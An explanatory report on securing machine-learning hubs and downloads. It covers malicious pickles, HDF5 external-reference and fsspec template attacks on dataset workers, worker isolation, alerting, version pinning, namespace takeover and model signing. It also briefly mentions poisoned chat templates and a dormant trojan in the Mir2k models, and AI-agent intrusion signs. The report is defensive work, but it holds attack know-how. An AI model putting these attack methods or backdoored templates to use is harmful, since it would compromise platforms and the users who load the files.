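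The result depends on how common malicious files are. At the rate that Zhao and colleagues found in 2024, 129 per million, the same hub would have about 29 malicious repositories, and roughly one alarm in nine would be real.

Hugging Face's actual results fit this pattern. Qin and colleagues collected the hub's verdicts on 8,859 pickle files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The hub had labelled 21 unsafe, but the researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Another 2,998 files, about a third of the total, carried a caution label that left the decision to the user. Liu and colleagues worry that people who see so many needless warnings will stop reading them, and that even careful users can't tell from a function's name whether it is dangerous.

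False alarms are less of a problem for the hub than for its users. If each of the 226 takes ten minutes to check, one employee can finish them in about a week, and everyone who downloads the files can use the results. A user who sees a warning has to check the file alone or guess whether it is safe.

### Scanning or restriction?

Scanning took little time in Qin and colleagues' test, about a fifth of a second per file for the older scanners and about four seconds for DITTO. A hub can scan everything it already stores without asking publishers or users to change anything, and it can remove a malicious file for everyone at once.

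Checking old files matters because there are so many of them. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026, compared with 44.9% of all popular repositories in Kellas and colleagues' earlier count. The two studies counted somewhat differently, but the gap suggests that pickle is becoming less common in new models while the old files stay in use.

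Scanning also makes attacks harder. A file that openly calls `os.system` is now unlikely to go unnoticed in an ordinary PyTorch archive, so an attacker has to find another function or a way to confuse the scanner. That may not take long, because Liu and colleagues' automated search produced more than a hundred usable functions, and language models have improved a great deal since then.

A restricted loader can block an attack without recognizing it. When Pradhan and colleagues retested 57 functions from that search, `weights_only` refused all of them, while Picklescan caught seven. Restricted loaders also refuse some harmless models, and every refusal gives users a reason to turn the protection off. PickleBall reduces this problem for some libraries but hasn't eliminated it.

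The evidence favours using a restricted loader as the main protection against malicious pickles, and scanning files beforehand to remove the more obvious attacks. A clean scan is a poor reason to turn `weights_only` off, because attackers can design files that pass the scanners.

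## Defences for platforms that process uploads

In July 2026, intruders got into Hugging Face's dataset workers using HDF5 files and a template expression, which a restricted pickle loader would not have stopped. A platform that opens strangers' files needs controls for every format it handles, and others that still help when an attacker finds a previously unknown flaw. The platform applies these controls in order, starting with the decision whether to open an upload at all.

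### Choosing what to open

Storing a file is much safer than processing it. A hub can therefore accept any format for storage and download but open only a short list of formats on its own servers. Each format left off the list removes a parser that an attacker could target. However, researchers whose field has its own format lose previews and search.

A list of file extensions isn't enough, because one library often calls another. Hugging Face's `datasets` library uses fsspec, and fsspec used Jinja2, so a dataset could reach a template engine that no list of supported formats would have mentioned. The platform has to trace which parsers, template engines and plugins each kind of upload can reach. For an imaginary hub, the result might look like this:

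| Upload | Code that opens it | What else it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| CSV table | Text reader | Nothing |
| Parquet table | Parquet reader | Decompression code |
| HDF5 file | HDF5 library | Compression plugins, other files on the worker |
| fsspec reference file | JSON reader, fsspec | A template engine, local files, web addresses |
| ZIP archive | Decompression code | The loader for every file inside |

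ryanvale's 2026 post on a Taiwanese IT forum, *下載 dataset 的那一刻，你其實已經在執行第三方程式* (roughly, "The moment you download a dataset, you are already running third-party code"), suggests four questions for each step: who supplied the code, which worker runs it, which files and identities it can reach, and which network addresses it can contact. A step is dangerous, whatever the file format, if it runs a stranger's code on a shared worker where that code can reach the worker's passwords and contact any network address.

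The list can also fail if a library detects the format automatically. The eight bytes that identify an HDF5 file may come at the start or after 512, 1,024 or 2,048 bytes and so on, so an HDF5 file can begin with other data. The platform should choose the loader itself and reject any file that loader can't read.

### Finding references without following them

HDF5 stores references to other files separately from the data values, so a program can list them without opening those files, as Heber (2026) recommends for inspection services. In h5py, a dataset's `external` property lists the outside files that hold its bytes, `is_virtual` shows whether it is a virtual dataset, and `get` with `getlink=True` returns an external link without following it.

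dclab's *Tools for linking HDF5 datasets across files* includes a working check of this kind. dclab is a Python library for measurements of cells, and its developers had in mind web servers such as DCOR, a public repository for those measurements. The check goes through a file recursively and stops with an error, giving the location, if it finds external raw storage, a virtual dataset or an external link.

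A check for references to outside files in an HDF5 upload is easy to get wrong. The usual h5py functions for visiting everything in a file, `visit` and `visititems`, skip external links, so a check that relies on them alone would miss those links. Keras's developers left virtual datasets, which can also read from other files, out of their check. If a platform allows links between files in the same upload, it has to check each linked file too, because a file that links only within the upload can lead to another that links outside it.

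During inspection, the hub should also compare declared sizes with a limit, before the loader reserves any memory. A limit per array isn't enough. If a hub allows 2 gigabytes per array, a file that declares 10,000 arrays of 100 megabytes each would pass, even though the arrays total a terabyte. The hub therefore also needs a limit on the upload's total declared size. It needs another on decompressed size, because common compression methods can shrink a long run of zeros about a thousandfold, so a 50-megabyte upload could expand to about 50 gigabytes.

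These limits will also exclude some genuine simulation results. The hub can still store those files without a preview, or preview only the first hundred rows, since HDF5 allows partial reads. The library still has to decompress every block that contains any of those rows, so the limits have to apply to the blocks too.

Reading a file's metadata also carries some risk. The HDF Group's *Release of HDF5 2.2.0 and Two August Events (Newsletter #210)* (2026) lists three vulnerabilities fixed in the new version, including one in which a malformed file could cause a write outside the memory reserved for it. An inspection program that uses the HDF5 library should therefore run in the same kind of isolated worker as the loader.

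### Checking and reading the same file

An inspection can pass one file and the loader can then open another. Suppose a worker handles an upload in these steps:

1. The worker inspects `tides.h5` in the latest version of a repository and finds no references.
2. The uploader replaces `tides.h5` with a version that has one.
3. The loader fetches `tides.h5` from the latest version and reads it.

Both programs worked correctly, but the worker still read a file that nobody had inspected. As a first remedy, the platform can copy the upload to immutable storage on arrival, record its cryptographic hash, and give both programs that same copy.

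The second defence is to open the file once and use the same handle for both inspection and processing. A handle is the operating system's connection to an open file, and on Linux it stays attached to that file even if someone puts another file under the same name. The handle doesn't stop someone from overwriting the file's contents, so the copy must also be unchangeable. Heber and Pourmal call an inspection result "advisory" unless the platform ties it to the handle or to a verified fingerprint.

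The target of a permitted reference can change. A reference to `part1.bin` in the upload's own folder is harmless until somebody replaces `part1.bin` with a symbolic link to a password file. The loader has to check where each reference leads at the moment it opens the target, and refuse any that lead outside the folder.

A subtler failure occurs when the scanner and the loader interpret the same bytes differently, as often happens with pickle scanners. A check is therefore most reliable inside the library that reads the data, where it can use the same interpretation as the loader.

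### Loading with the risky features off

Inspection can miss things, so the loader should enforce the same restrictions. For HDF5 files, it should refuse all three kinds of reference and any plugin. For models, it should refuse code from the repository, pickles unless they are opened with a restricted unpickler, and old formats that rebuild functions.

Heber and Pourmal note that an application can turn off HDF5 plugins by calling `H5PLset_loading_state(0)` or by setting the environment variable `HDF5_PLUGIN_PRELOAD` to `::`. The program that starts the worker can also clear `HDF5_PLUGIN_PATH`, which sets where the library looks for plugins. With plugins off, the worker can't read files compressed with a method that needs one. If many users depend on a particular plugin, the hub can install it in a protected folder and allow only that plugin.

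Another variable, `HDF5_EXTFILE_PREFIX`, sets the folder in which HDF5 looks for external raw data. HDF5 can still read files outside that folder, because it ignores the prefix when a reference gives an absolute path. The worker still has to reject absolute paths and paths that use `..` to leave the folder.

Template fields should be plain text or plain numbers. fsspec's rule for generating offsets, `{{(i + 1) * 1000}}`, could be three numbers instead: a start of 1,000, a step of 1,000 and a count of 5. The loader would get the same five offsets by repeated addition, without evaluating an expression, but it would need a limit on the count. Publishers with irregular offsets would have to list them all, which would make the file longer.

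A hub that only displays a chat template can treat it as text too. If the hub lets visitors chat with a model, it has to run the template, and a sandboxed template engine is necessary but weak on its own. Jinja2's sandbox runs in the same Python process as the program that uses it, so a single oversight in what it blocks can give the template access to everything the process can reach. Jinja2's developers closed one such gap in version 3.1.5 (December 2024) and another in version 3.1.6 (March 2025). Both gaps let a template indirectly reach Python's ordinary text-formatting method. Even a perfect in-process sandbox wouldn't stop a template from using up the worker's time or reading an object that the programmer had carelessly passed to it.

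### Workers with nothing worth stealing

If all of these checks fail, the damage depends on what the worker can access. The HDF Group recommends isolating workers from credentials and sensitive source code, and running them with minimal file access.

A worker can do without credentials if a separate program, called the dispatcher here, moves the files and never interprets them:

1. The dispatcher copies an upload into a folder that the worker can read but not change.
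2. It starts a fresh worker with that folder, an empty folder for results, and no passwords or keys in its settings.
3. The worker writes its preview into the second folder and stops.
4. The dispatcher destroys the worker and puts the results in quarantine.
5. Another program checks their format and size, then publishes them.

The dispatcher has credentials, so an attacker who took it over would gain a great deal. But it only copies bytes, so an upload has little opportunity to influence it. The program in step 5 must not run the original loader again, because that would defeat the purpose of the quarantine. ryanvale divides the work the same way and notes that the second program needs few permissions because its job is so routine.

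Some services can't work this way, perhaps because a job has to fetch many files while it runs. The dispatcher can then give the worker a temporary credential that lets it read one dataset and write to one folder, and that expires soon after the job should have finished. As ryanvale points out, hiding a permanent password under another name in the settings doesn't help, because anyone who finds it gets the same access.

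The worker's file system should contain the loader, the libraries it needs and the two folders. It should not contain the container software's control socket, which a program can use to start new containers. A platform can't hide the loader from a file-reading attack, so it should keep secrets out of the loader's source code.

Processing each upload in a new worker prevents an attacker who compromises one worker from using it to keep access, and keeps one user's files away from the next user's upload. If a hub processes 100,000 uploads a day and each worker takes two seconds to start, startup adds about 56 machine-hours a day, enough to occupy two or three servers full-time. The operator of a small platform might find the two-second delay acceptable for previews but annoying in a service where users wait for an answer.

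### Network access and credentials for clusters

A worker with a dispatcher needs no network connection. Without a dispatcher, the platform should block all outgoing traffic except to specific destinations. This restriction should also cover DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, because an intruder can hide stolen data in the lookups. Even allowing traffic to the hub is risky, since the July intruders controlled their workers through it.

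The platform should have a separate rule that blocks access to the cloud metadata service. Every rented server can reach this service at a special address, and that traffic might not pass through the firewall on the company's internet connection. The block should cover the whole worker, not only the dataset library. A worker that doesn't use the Kubernetes API should also run without the token that Kubernetes gives each pod by default.

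Network rules written for one environment may not apply where a job actually runs. ryanvale gives the example of GitHub's AI code reviewer, which runs behind a firewall by default. Customers who run the reviewer on their own machines don't automatically get that firewall. The simplest test is to start a worker in the production environment and try to reach a forbidden address from it.

A program that manages several clusters should have a separate credential for each, with only the permissions it uses there. An intruder who steals one credential can then access only one cluster, whereas the broker credential in the July breach gave access to many. Separate credentials mean more keys to issue and replace, which is practical only if most of this is automated. They also add little protection if the program stores them all in one place that an intruder can read.

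### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

How strongly a platform can isolate a worker from the server it runs on depends mainly on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network.

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Small virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What separates the worker from the server | The server's own kernel, which keeps programs apart | A substitute kernel that handles most of the worker's requests itself | A complete kernel of the worker's own, on simulated hardware |
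| What an intruder usually needs to get out | A flaw in the server's kernel, or a careless setting | A flaw in gVisor and then a way past the restrictions around it | A flaw in the virtual machine software |
| Main cost | Very little | Slower file access and system calls, and some programs don't run | More memory, slower starts, and a server that supports virtualization |

Google's gVisor and Amazon's Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, are both sensible choices for processing files from anonymous uploaders, because a malicious file may be able to take over the parser that reads it. With ordinary containers, all the workers on a server share one large kernel, so a single kernel flaw can expose them all.

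Stronger isolation would probably not have stopped the July breach. A program in a virtual machine can read any secrets in its settings as easily as one in a container, and the intruders took over the first server without exploiting a kernel flaw. A platform that can afford only one improvement should remove secrets from its workers rather than replace its containers.

A platform can also restrict which system calls (requests to the kernel) a worker may make. HDF5-UDF's *Security considerations* describes an early use of this with HDF5. HDF5-UDF lets a file contain small programs that calculate a dataset when somebody reads it. It assigns each program's author to a trust profile, which lists the permitted system calls. A preview worker could have a short list too, since it has no reason to start other programs. But it must open and read files, and a system call filter normally can't distinguish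 between file names, so the filter wouldn't have blocked the HDF5 attack either.

### Alerts that reach somebody

A processing worker does the same few things all day, which makes it easier to monitor than a programmer's laptop. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, recommends watching for four results of an attack instead of particular tools or malware:

- A worker starts a command line, a download tool or a decoder.
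- A program collects passwords or keys from settings or files.
- Somebody uses those credentials, for example to list a cluster's secrets.
- A program contacts an unusual address, often after encoding or splitting up data.

The first rule would have missed the HDF5 attack, because the worker's own Python process read the files and started no other process. To catch such an attack, the loader has to record every file outside the upload's folder that it opens or refuses to open. Attempts to open these files are rare enough in legitimate datasets that even blocked ones deserve attention.

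Monitoring the worker alone isn't enough, because stolen credentials can be used from elsewhere. Elastic also recommends collecting Kubernetes and cloud provider audit logs, which record requests for new tokens and reads of stored secrets. Elastic doesn't claim complete coverage, and it replayed the breach using mock data based on public reports, so the replay doesn't show that these rules would have caught the intruders in time.

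Elastic also lists signs of an AI agent, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded or following a skilled step with a malformed command. It suggests using these signs as context for other alerts, since a poorly written script can look much the same.

An alert also has to reach a person, which didn't happen soon enough at Hugging Face in July. A platform can test its alerts by uploading a harmless file that tries to read a decoy outside its folder, preferably on a weekend night, and timing how long it takes for someone to be paged. False alarms will also wake people, who will start to ignore pages if this happens too often. It makes sense to page staff only for the few events that a healthy worker process never produces and leave other alerts for office hours.

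### One hostile dataset

Suppose a hub opens CSV, Parquet and HDF5 files, and a stranger uploads a dataset of tide measurements. The dataset includes `tides.h5`, which uses HDF5's external raw storage to read its water levels from the file that lists the worker's settings. It also includes `index.json`, an fsspec reference file whose offset field contains an expression that would run a command if evaluated. The table shows what each control does if all the earlier ones have failed.

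| Control | `tides.h5` | `index.json` |
|---|---|---|
| List of formats | Lets it through, because the hub supports HDF5 | **Stops it**: reference files aren't on the list |
| Inspection | **Stops it**: the check finds external storage | **Stops it**: the offset isn't a number |
| Loader defaults | **Stops it**: the loader refuses to open the outside file | **Stops it**: the loader doesn't evaluate expressions |
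| No secrets in the worker | The preview shows a few harmless settings | The command runs but finds no passwords |
| Network rules | No effect, because the preview itself carries the data out | The command can't reach the metadata service or its author |
| gVisor or a virtual machine | No effect | The command stays inside the worker unless it has another flaw to use |
| Fresh worker for each job | Other users' files aren't there to read | The command ends with the job |
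| Separate, narrow credentials | Anything left in the settings by mistake opens very little | The same |
| Alerts | The log shows that the loader opened a file outside the folder | An unexpected program starts, and somebody's phone rings |

Once `tides.h5` gets past the loader, protection depends almost entirely on what the worker contains. Network rules and virtual machines don't help, because the worker is meant to read a file and return rows. Controls after the loader matter much more for `index.json`, because an attacker who can run a command can look for another way out.

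The defences in the table are less independent than they look. If the inspection program and the loader use the same function to find external references, and that function overlooks virtual datasets, both will fail on the same file. An empty worker protects against such shared mistakes because it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of every kind of reference.

### The HDF Group's seven controls

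Heber and Pourmal's audit proposes seven measures for applications that open HDF5 files, numbered APP-S1 to APP-S7. The numbers don't indicate priority.

| Measure | What an application or its developers should do |
|---|---|
| APP-S1: profile for untrusted files | Refuse plugins and outside files by default. Limit dimensions, number of objects, metadata, total size, memory and decompression |
| APP-S2: inspection tied to enforcement | Report problems before reserving memory, use the same open file or a verified copy, and check the targets again during loading |
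| APP-S3: safe model loaders | Refuse old formats that rebuild code, external datasets, plugins and oversized arrays |
| APP-S4: outside files only by choice | Refuse complete paths, paths that leave the folder, and searches of the current folder. Allow only a named folder or list, and log every use |
| APP-S5: plugins treated as code | Load them only from protected, approved folders, and isolate any that are indispensable |
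| APP-S6: version reporting | State which HDF5 version and features the software contains and how it treats plugins and outside files |
| APP-S7: labels for security notices | Say whether a flaw is in the HDF5 library, a tool, a plugin, an outside reference or the application |

The last two measures help people find out whether a flaw affects them, but don't block anything. Finding out is hard because Python packages often include their own copy of HDF5, so an administrator who updates the server's copy may unknowingly leave an older one in use. Clear labels might also have prevented some of the argument about whether the July breach involved "an HDF5 vulnerability".

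Heber and Pourmal expect each of the first six defences to take a medium amount of work and the labels to take little. They don't want platforms to wait until all of this work is finished before acting. If a service still follows references in untrusted uploads and can read sensitive files, it should stop or isolate that processing before the next untrusted job, and no later than 24 hours after someone notices the problem.

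The seven measures cover only HDF5. They do not cover template engines, so a platform could adopt all seven and still run a command from `index.json`. They also leave out most of the design of clusters and credentials. No one has yet shown that the measures work as a set, and the HDF Group's *HDF5 beyond the file* warns against treating any of the audit's proposals as already adopted or effective.

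### What HDF5 itself offers so far

The h5py maintainers' objection that checking every dataset is laborious has some merit, because a large file may contain hundreds of thousands of objects. dclab shows that a project can do these checks, but thousands of other projects would have to write or copy the same code. The maintainers' request to HDF5's developers became GitHub issue 6618.

The issue asks for one set of controls over external raw storage, external links and virtual datasets, which would apply before the library opens anything. This and three related efforts had reached different stages by late August 2026:

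| Project | Purpose | State |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 6618 | One set of controls for all outside files | Under discussion |
| Untrusted-file profile | A setting that makes HDF5 refuse risky features and enforce limits | Proposed |
| h5policy | A separate program that inspects files against such profiles | Working prototype |
| Signed plugins | HDF5 loads only plugins with a trusted signature | Released in HDF5 2.2.0, but optional |

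The proposal has four profiles. The `legacy` and `trusted-fast` profiles would accept old files whose structure is ambiguous, `forensic` would accept them with a warning, and `untrusted-strict` would reject them. An upload service would normally use `untrusted-strict`, while an investigator examining a suspicious file might prefer `forensic`.

h5policy already applies four profiles and gives reasons for its verdicts in a form that other programs can read. But it runs separately from the HDF5 library, so its verdict is only advice unless the platform ties it to the file that the library later opens. Its developers can't simply move the code into HDF5 either. h5policy belongs to a project with a GPL licence, which requires programs that include its code to be shared on the same terms, while HDF5 has a more permissive one.

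The HDF Group's *H5Policy × SSP SIG integration* reports six tests against HDF5 2.2.0 as evidence for five security controls. One test covers refusing to follow external links, another covers classifying the paths in virtual datasets, and a third covers the division by zero that the auditors had found in a development version. The inclusion of the third test suggests that the released version crashes too. Six tests are a small start for a format this complicated, and the page lists wider coverage as unfinished.

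According to a separate record in the same project, HDF5 opens an external file before it has finished checking the reference to it. Heber and Pourmal didn't investigate this. If the record is correct, a check inside the library could come too late unless the developers also reorder these steps.

Signed plugins are the one part that platforms can use now. Song, Breitenfeld and Byna presented the idea in *Securing HDF5 Plugins with Digital Signatures* at a workshop in 2025. HDF5 2.2.0, announced on 30 July 2026, includes `h5sign`, a tool for signing plugins, and lets administrators keep a list of trusted keys and revoke signatures. Signature checking stays off unless somebody builds the library with `HDF5_REQUIRE_SIGNED_PLUGINS=ON`. Platforms also have to protect the list of keys, sign the approved plugins, and test that HDF5 rejects an unsigned one. A signature shows who approved a plugin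 and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed plugin can still have bugs or use too much memory.

### Scientists who need outside files

Stricter defaults would interfere with ordinary research. In a forum thread, *External links pointing to S3 object store*, a user wanted HDF5 files to link to data in cloud storage, possibly with different credentials for each location or object. The user planned to handle this in their own software for now. In *Help shape HDF5 safety, security, and privacy*, the HDF Group asks users what would break if HDF5 became more cautious about outside files and plugins.

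A public hub can refuse to follow such links on its own workers and leave the user's computer to follow them later. That computer uses the user's credentials, so the file gains no access that the user doesn't have. If an observatory uses a small HDF5 file to describe a 500-gigabyte raw file, the hub can accept both in one upload and allow references between them, provided the paths stay inside the upload's folder. Copying the measurements into a single HDF5 file would be safer still, but would mean rewriting all 500 gigabytes.

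When a platform refuses to follow a reference, it should tell the user. The HDF Group's *About myHDF5*, the help page for a browser-based viewer, explains that the viewer supports neither external links nor virtual datasets, and that it shows a clear error only for the links. HDF5 normally fills the missing parts of a virtual dataset with a default value such as zero, so a researcher previewing tide measurements might see zeros and conclude that the gauge had broken, when in fact the platform had refused to open a file.

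## Defences for people who download models and datasets

People who download a file from a hub can't see how the hub handled it, and a clean scan is only weak evidence that the file is safe. But they can control which version they receive, check who published it, and limit what it can do when they load it.

### Pinning a version

People who download a model can keep using the version they tested by specifying its commit. For example, `from_pretrained("tidelab/gauge")` fetches the latest version of an imaginary Hugging Face model, which may differ from the version the user tested. Adding `revision=` with the tested commit's identifier prevents this. Git, the version-control system behind Hugging Face's repositories, calculates this 40-character identifier from the files and their history, so changing a file changes the identifier. A branch name such as `main` or a tag such as `v1.0` is less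 reliable, because the publisher can later attach it to other files.

Pinning a download to a specific commit keeps its files from changing but doesn't show that they are safe, so someone has to review them before pinning. Düzgün's scan of 26 November 2026 caught the Mir2k account on the day it replaced its models' clean chat templates with poisoned ones. Pinning the new commit would have kept the poisoned template, and even an earlier commit with the clean template contained a dormant trojan.

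Transformers can load a model's Python code from a different repository than the rest of the model, and that code needs a separate pin, set with `code_revision`.

Users can pin a dataset to a commit in the same way. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, point out that the `datasets` library doesn't compare downloaded files with their recorded checksums by default. Turning this check on catches damaged downloads but does little to detect malicious files, because the dataset's publisher normally supplies the expected checksums.

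Few projects pin the version of the models they use. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 open-source projects that use pretrained models and found that only 47 (12%) did so. Some developers also misunderstand what pinning does. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 600 developer discussions and found people who thought setting a revision also turned on `trust_remote_code`, or the reverse.

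### When a stranger takes over a name

Pinning matters most when the account behind a name changes hands. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, research for Unit 42, showed how this can happen on Hugging Face:

1. The owners of `tidelab` delete their account.
2. Hugging Face makes the name available again.
3. A stranger registers `tidelab` and uploads a malicious model called `gauge`.
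4. The harbour authority's software requests `tidelab/gauge` as before and receives the stranger's files.

Between steps 1 and 3 the request fails, which might alert somebody. If the owners moved the model to a new account before deleting the old one, the request still succeeds, because Hugging Face redirects it from the old name to the new one. When a stranger registers the old account and uploads a model under the old name, the redirection stops and the authority's software receives the stranger's model instead.

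The same thing could happen to customers of cloud companies that never dealt with Hugging Face directly. The catalogues in Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry include Hugging Face models, and both still listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. Saraf and Balassiano registered one abandoned name from each catalogue, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, and deployed it through the cloud service. On Vertex AI they reached a container with limited access, while on Azure they got the permissions of the customer's endpoint (the service that runs the model), which could give an attacker a first foothold in that customer's systems. They also found vulnerable models on Kaggle and vulnerable references in thousands of open-source projects.

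After Saraf and Balassiano reported the risk to Google in February 2025, Google began scanning its catalogue daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment. A daily scan might still miss an account name that a stranger registers within hours of its deletion, because the account would exist again by the next scan. Saraf and Balassiano also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describe no change at either company and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

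Pinning a commit stops this attack. The stranger's new repository doesn't contain the commit, so the request fails. If the stranger has kept a copy of the original repository and uploads that commit too, the user receives the original files.

### Signing a model, step by step

Unlike a commit identifier, a digital signature can show who published the files, if the downloader already knows whose signature to expect. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for model signatures in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format.

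The format relies on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and a tiny change gives a completely different code. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives a code beginning `2cf24dba` for "hello" and `185f8db3` for "Hello". Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

1. The publisher's software calculates the hash of each file in the model's folder.
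2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the result as a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The downloader's software uses the matching public key to check that the publisher signed this manifest.
5. It calculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

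Suppose somebody has altered the chat template of `tidelab/gauge` since `tidelab` signed it. Step 5 would give a result like this, with made-up hashes cut to eight characters:

| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the download | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | `7d1a09c4` | `7d1a09c4` | Yes |
| `chat_template.jinja` | `e2b85f30` | `96d07e1c` | **No** |
| `model.safetensors` | `41c6fa9b` | `41c6fa9b` | Yes |

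Verification fails for the whole model. If the attacker puts the new hash in the manifest, the signature no longer matches, and making a new signature requires the private key.

Publishers who don't want to look after a private key for years can use Sigstore, a free signing service. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the publisher proves their identity through an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where a company can look for models signed in its name without permission.

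The downloader has to tell the signature-checking software which identity to expect, because otherwise it would accept any valid signature, including an attacker's. The account that published the fake Privacy Filter in May 2026 could have validly signed its malware as "Open-OSS".

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. The publisher may still be malicious or careless, or may have lost control of the key.

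*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes signing only a model's weights or packaged program as common practice. This lets an attacker change a template or configuration file without invalidating the signature. A signature in the OpenSSF format can cover every file, which would prevent such changes as long as the user checks the signature when the model runs.

Most GGUF models are quantized, meaning that their weights are stored with fewer bits to make the model smaller. The person who quantizes a model is often not its original developer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) explains that this person's signature proves who made the smaller file but not that it matches the original. The paper proposes that they also sign a record of the exact inputs and settings, so that anyone can repeat the conversion and compare the results. This is a good solution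 for a large company, but few home users will download a much bigger model just to check the small one.

### How widely publishers sign and users check

According to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and marks them with a "Signed" badge. Users can check the signatures themselves with a free tool. Those who follow Nvidia's instructions download the public certificate from NGC, so they still have to trust NGC's server the first time. Saving the certificate and reusing it for later downloads reduces this dependence.

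It is less clear whether Kaggle has adopted the standard. HiddenLayer, which helped write it, lists Kaggle among hubs that are "actively adopting" it, but OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the work there as an experiment and a prototype. The prototype signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Uploaders didn't have to do any extra work, but someone who stole an uploader's account would also get a valid signature. Google (2025) said in April that it planned to build its signing library into hubs' upload systems. Hugging Face lets publishers sign individual commits with GPG, an older system, but doesn't require it.

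Signature verification lags behind model signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026) found that verifying signatures on the servers that run models was still manual. Red Hat distributes a tool that checks a model before a Kubernetes pod starts, but only in pods that an administrator has labelled for it.

### Loading an unfamiliar model

It is safest to separate downloading from loading, although `from_pretrained` normally does both at once:

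1. Download a pinned commit into an empty folder with a tool that only copies files.
2. Check the signature, if there is one, and read the configuration, the chat template and any Python code.
3. Start a container that can read this folder but has no network connection, no passwords in its settings and no access to the user's own files.
4. Load the model there with up-to-date libraries, safetensors weights and remote code off.
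5. If nothing looks wrong, copy the files to an internal mirror, and let other machines load the model only from there.

The container in step 3 should not include the user's home folder, because Hugging Face's software normally saves the user's access token there. In step 4, the Transformers option `use_safetensors=True` makes loading fail if the repository has no safetensors weights, so the library can't load a pickle instead. If a model exists only as a pickle, PyTorch's `weights_only` mode is the next best choice.

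These steps take perhaps an hour for each new model, which is reasonable for a company but a lot to ask of a student trying out ten models in an afternoon. The student can get most of the same protection by running the models in a free online notebook that holds no passwords or private files.

None of these practices is enough alone:

| Practice | A known case that it would not have stopped |
|---|---|
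| Use safetensors weights | Salesforce's Uni2TS loaded only safetensors, but a hostile configuration file could still run code |
| Leave remote code off | CVE-2026-4372 let a configuration file run code anyway |
| Keep libraries up to date | Attackers put malware in new releases of the YOLO library |
| Load in an isolated container | The Mir2k models did their harm later, when a user copied a command out of an answer and ran it |
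| Keep an internal mirror | On Vertex AI, an attacker could swap a company's own model while the company was uploading it |

The December 2024 attack on the YOLO library affected people because they had updated promptly. Nguyen and colleagues report that the attackers altered the files that download and load models so that they ran cryptocurrency-mining software. Waiting a few days before installing a routine release would avoid most such attacks, since somebody usually notices them quickly. Security fixes shouldn't wait, but users can't always tell them from routine releases, as happened with the release that fixed CVE-2026-4372.

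Unit 42 demonstrated the Vertex AI attack in June 2026. According to VPN Central's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack and Poison*, Google's software placed uploads in temporary storage with a predictable name unless the customer chose another. An attacker could create storage under that name first, receive the customer's model, and replace it before Vertex AI loaded it. The customer's reviewed copy would have stayed intact, but a signature check on the server that loads the model would have caught the swap.

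Official guidance recommends several of the same steps. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and foreign partner agencies advise organizations to inspect a downloaded model in a separate secure area before running it in their main environment. In Special Publication 800-218A (2024), the US standards institute NIST recommends verifying the integrity and origin of models and datasets and scanning them before use.

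*AI Data Security* (2025), also from the NSA, CISA and partners, warns about datasets that consist of web addresses. If a site's registration lapses, a stranger can buy the address and serve different data from it, much as a stranger can take over a deleted account name. The agencies recommend that people who compile such datasets publish a hash for each item. All this advice is voluntary for private companies and predates the July 2026 breach.

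### How people read "safe"

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, surveyed people who work with machine learning about four short programs that load a shared model. The programs differed in the library they used and in whether its protective setting was on. The researchers didn't reveal that the survey was about security. These are the answers of the 53 participants who had loaded or shared models before:

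| Program | Average comfort, from 1 to 10 | Worried that the model could run code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode` off | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, `safe_mode` on | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 |

Eight of the 53 participants still worried with `safe_mode` on. Four of those eight were security specialists, although only nine of all the participants were. Participants were partly right to feel safer with `safe_mode` on, because it blocks some attacks. But the same researchers had found several ways around it, including a model that switched the setting off while loading. Participants were also more reassured by `safe_mode` than by `weights_only`, which permits far less. The name `safe_mode` may be one reason. Another may be that the survey told participants they would have to get the PyTorch model's code separately, which is itself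 a risk.

Of the 53 respondents, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files. To test whether scanning justifies that confidence, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their own attacks to Hugging Face with the company's permission. Two of the attacks used Skops, a format for smaller models that Hugging Face introduced as a secure alternative to pickle. None of the hub's scanners supported the format, yet one returned "not a model", another returned "No issue", and the hub's overall label was "Safe". The hub also labelled a harmless Keras model "Unsafe", although the model's Lambda layer did nothing. Users should look at the individual scan results, because the overall label doesn't show whether any scanner could analyse the file.

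The survey is small, and its participants came from social media and the researchers' contacts, so its percentages may not apply to practitioners in general. The developer discussions that Siddiq and colleagues read are more numerous, but people mostly post when something has gone wrong. Some of those developers thought `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to read a model's descriptive data.

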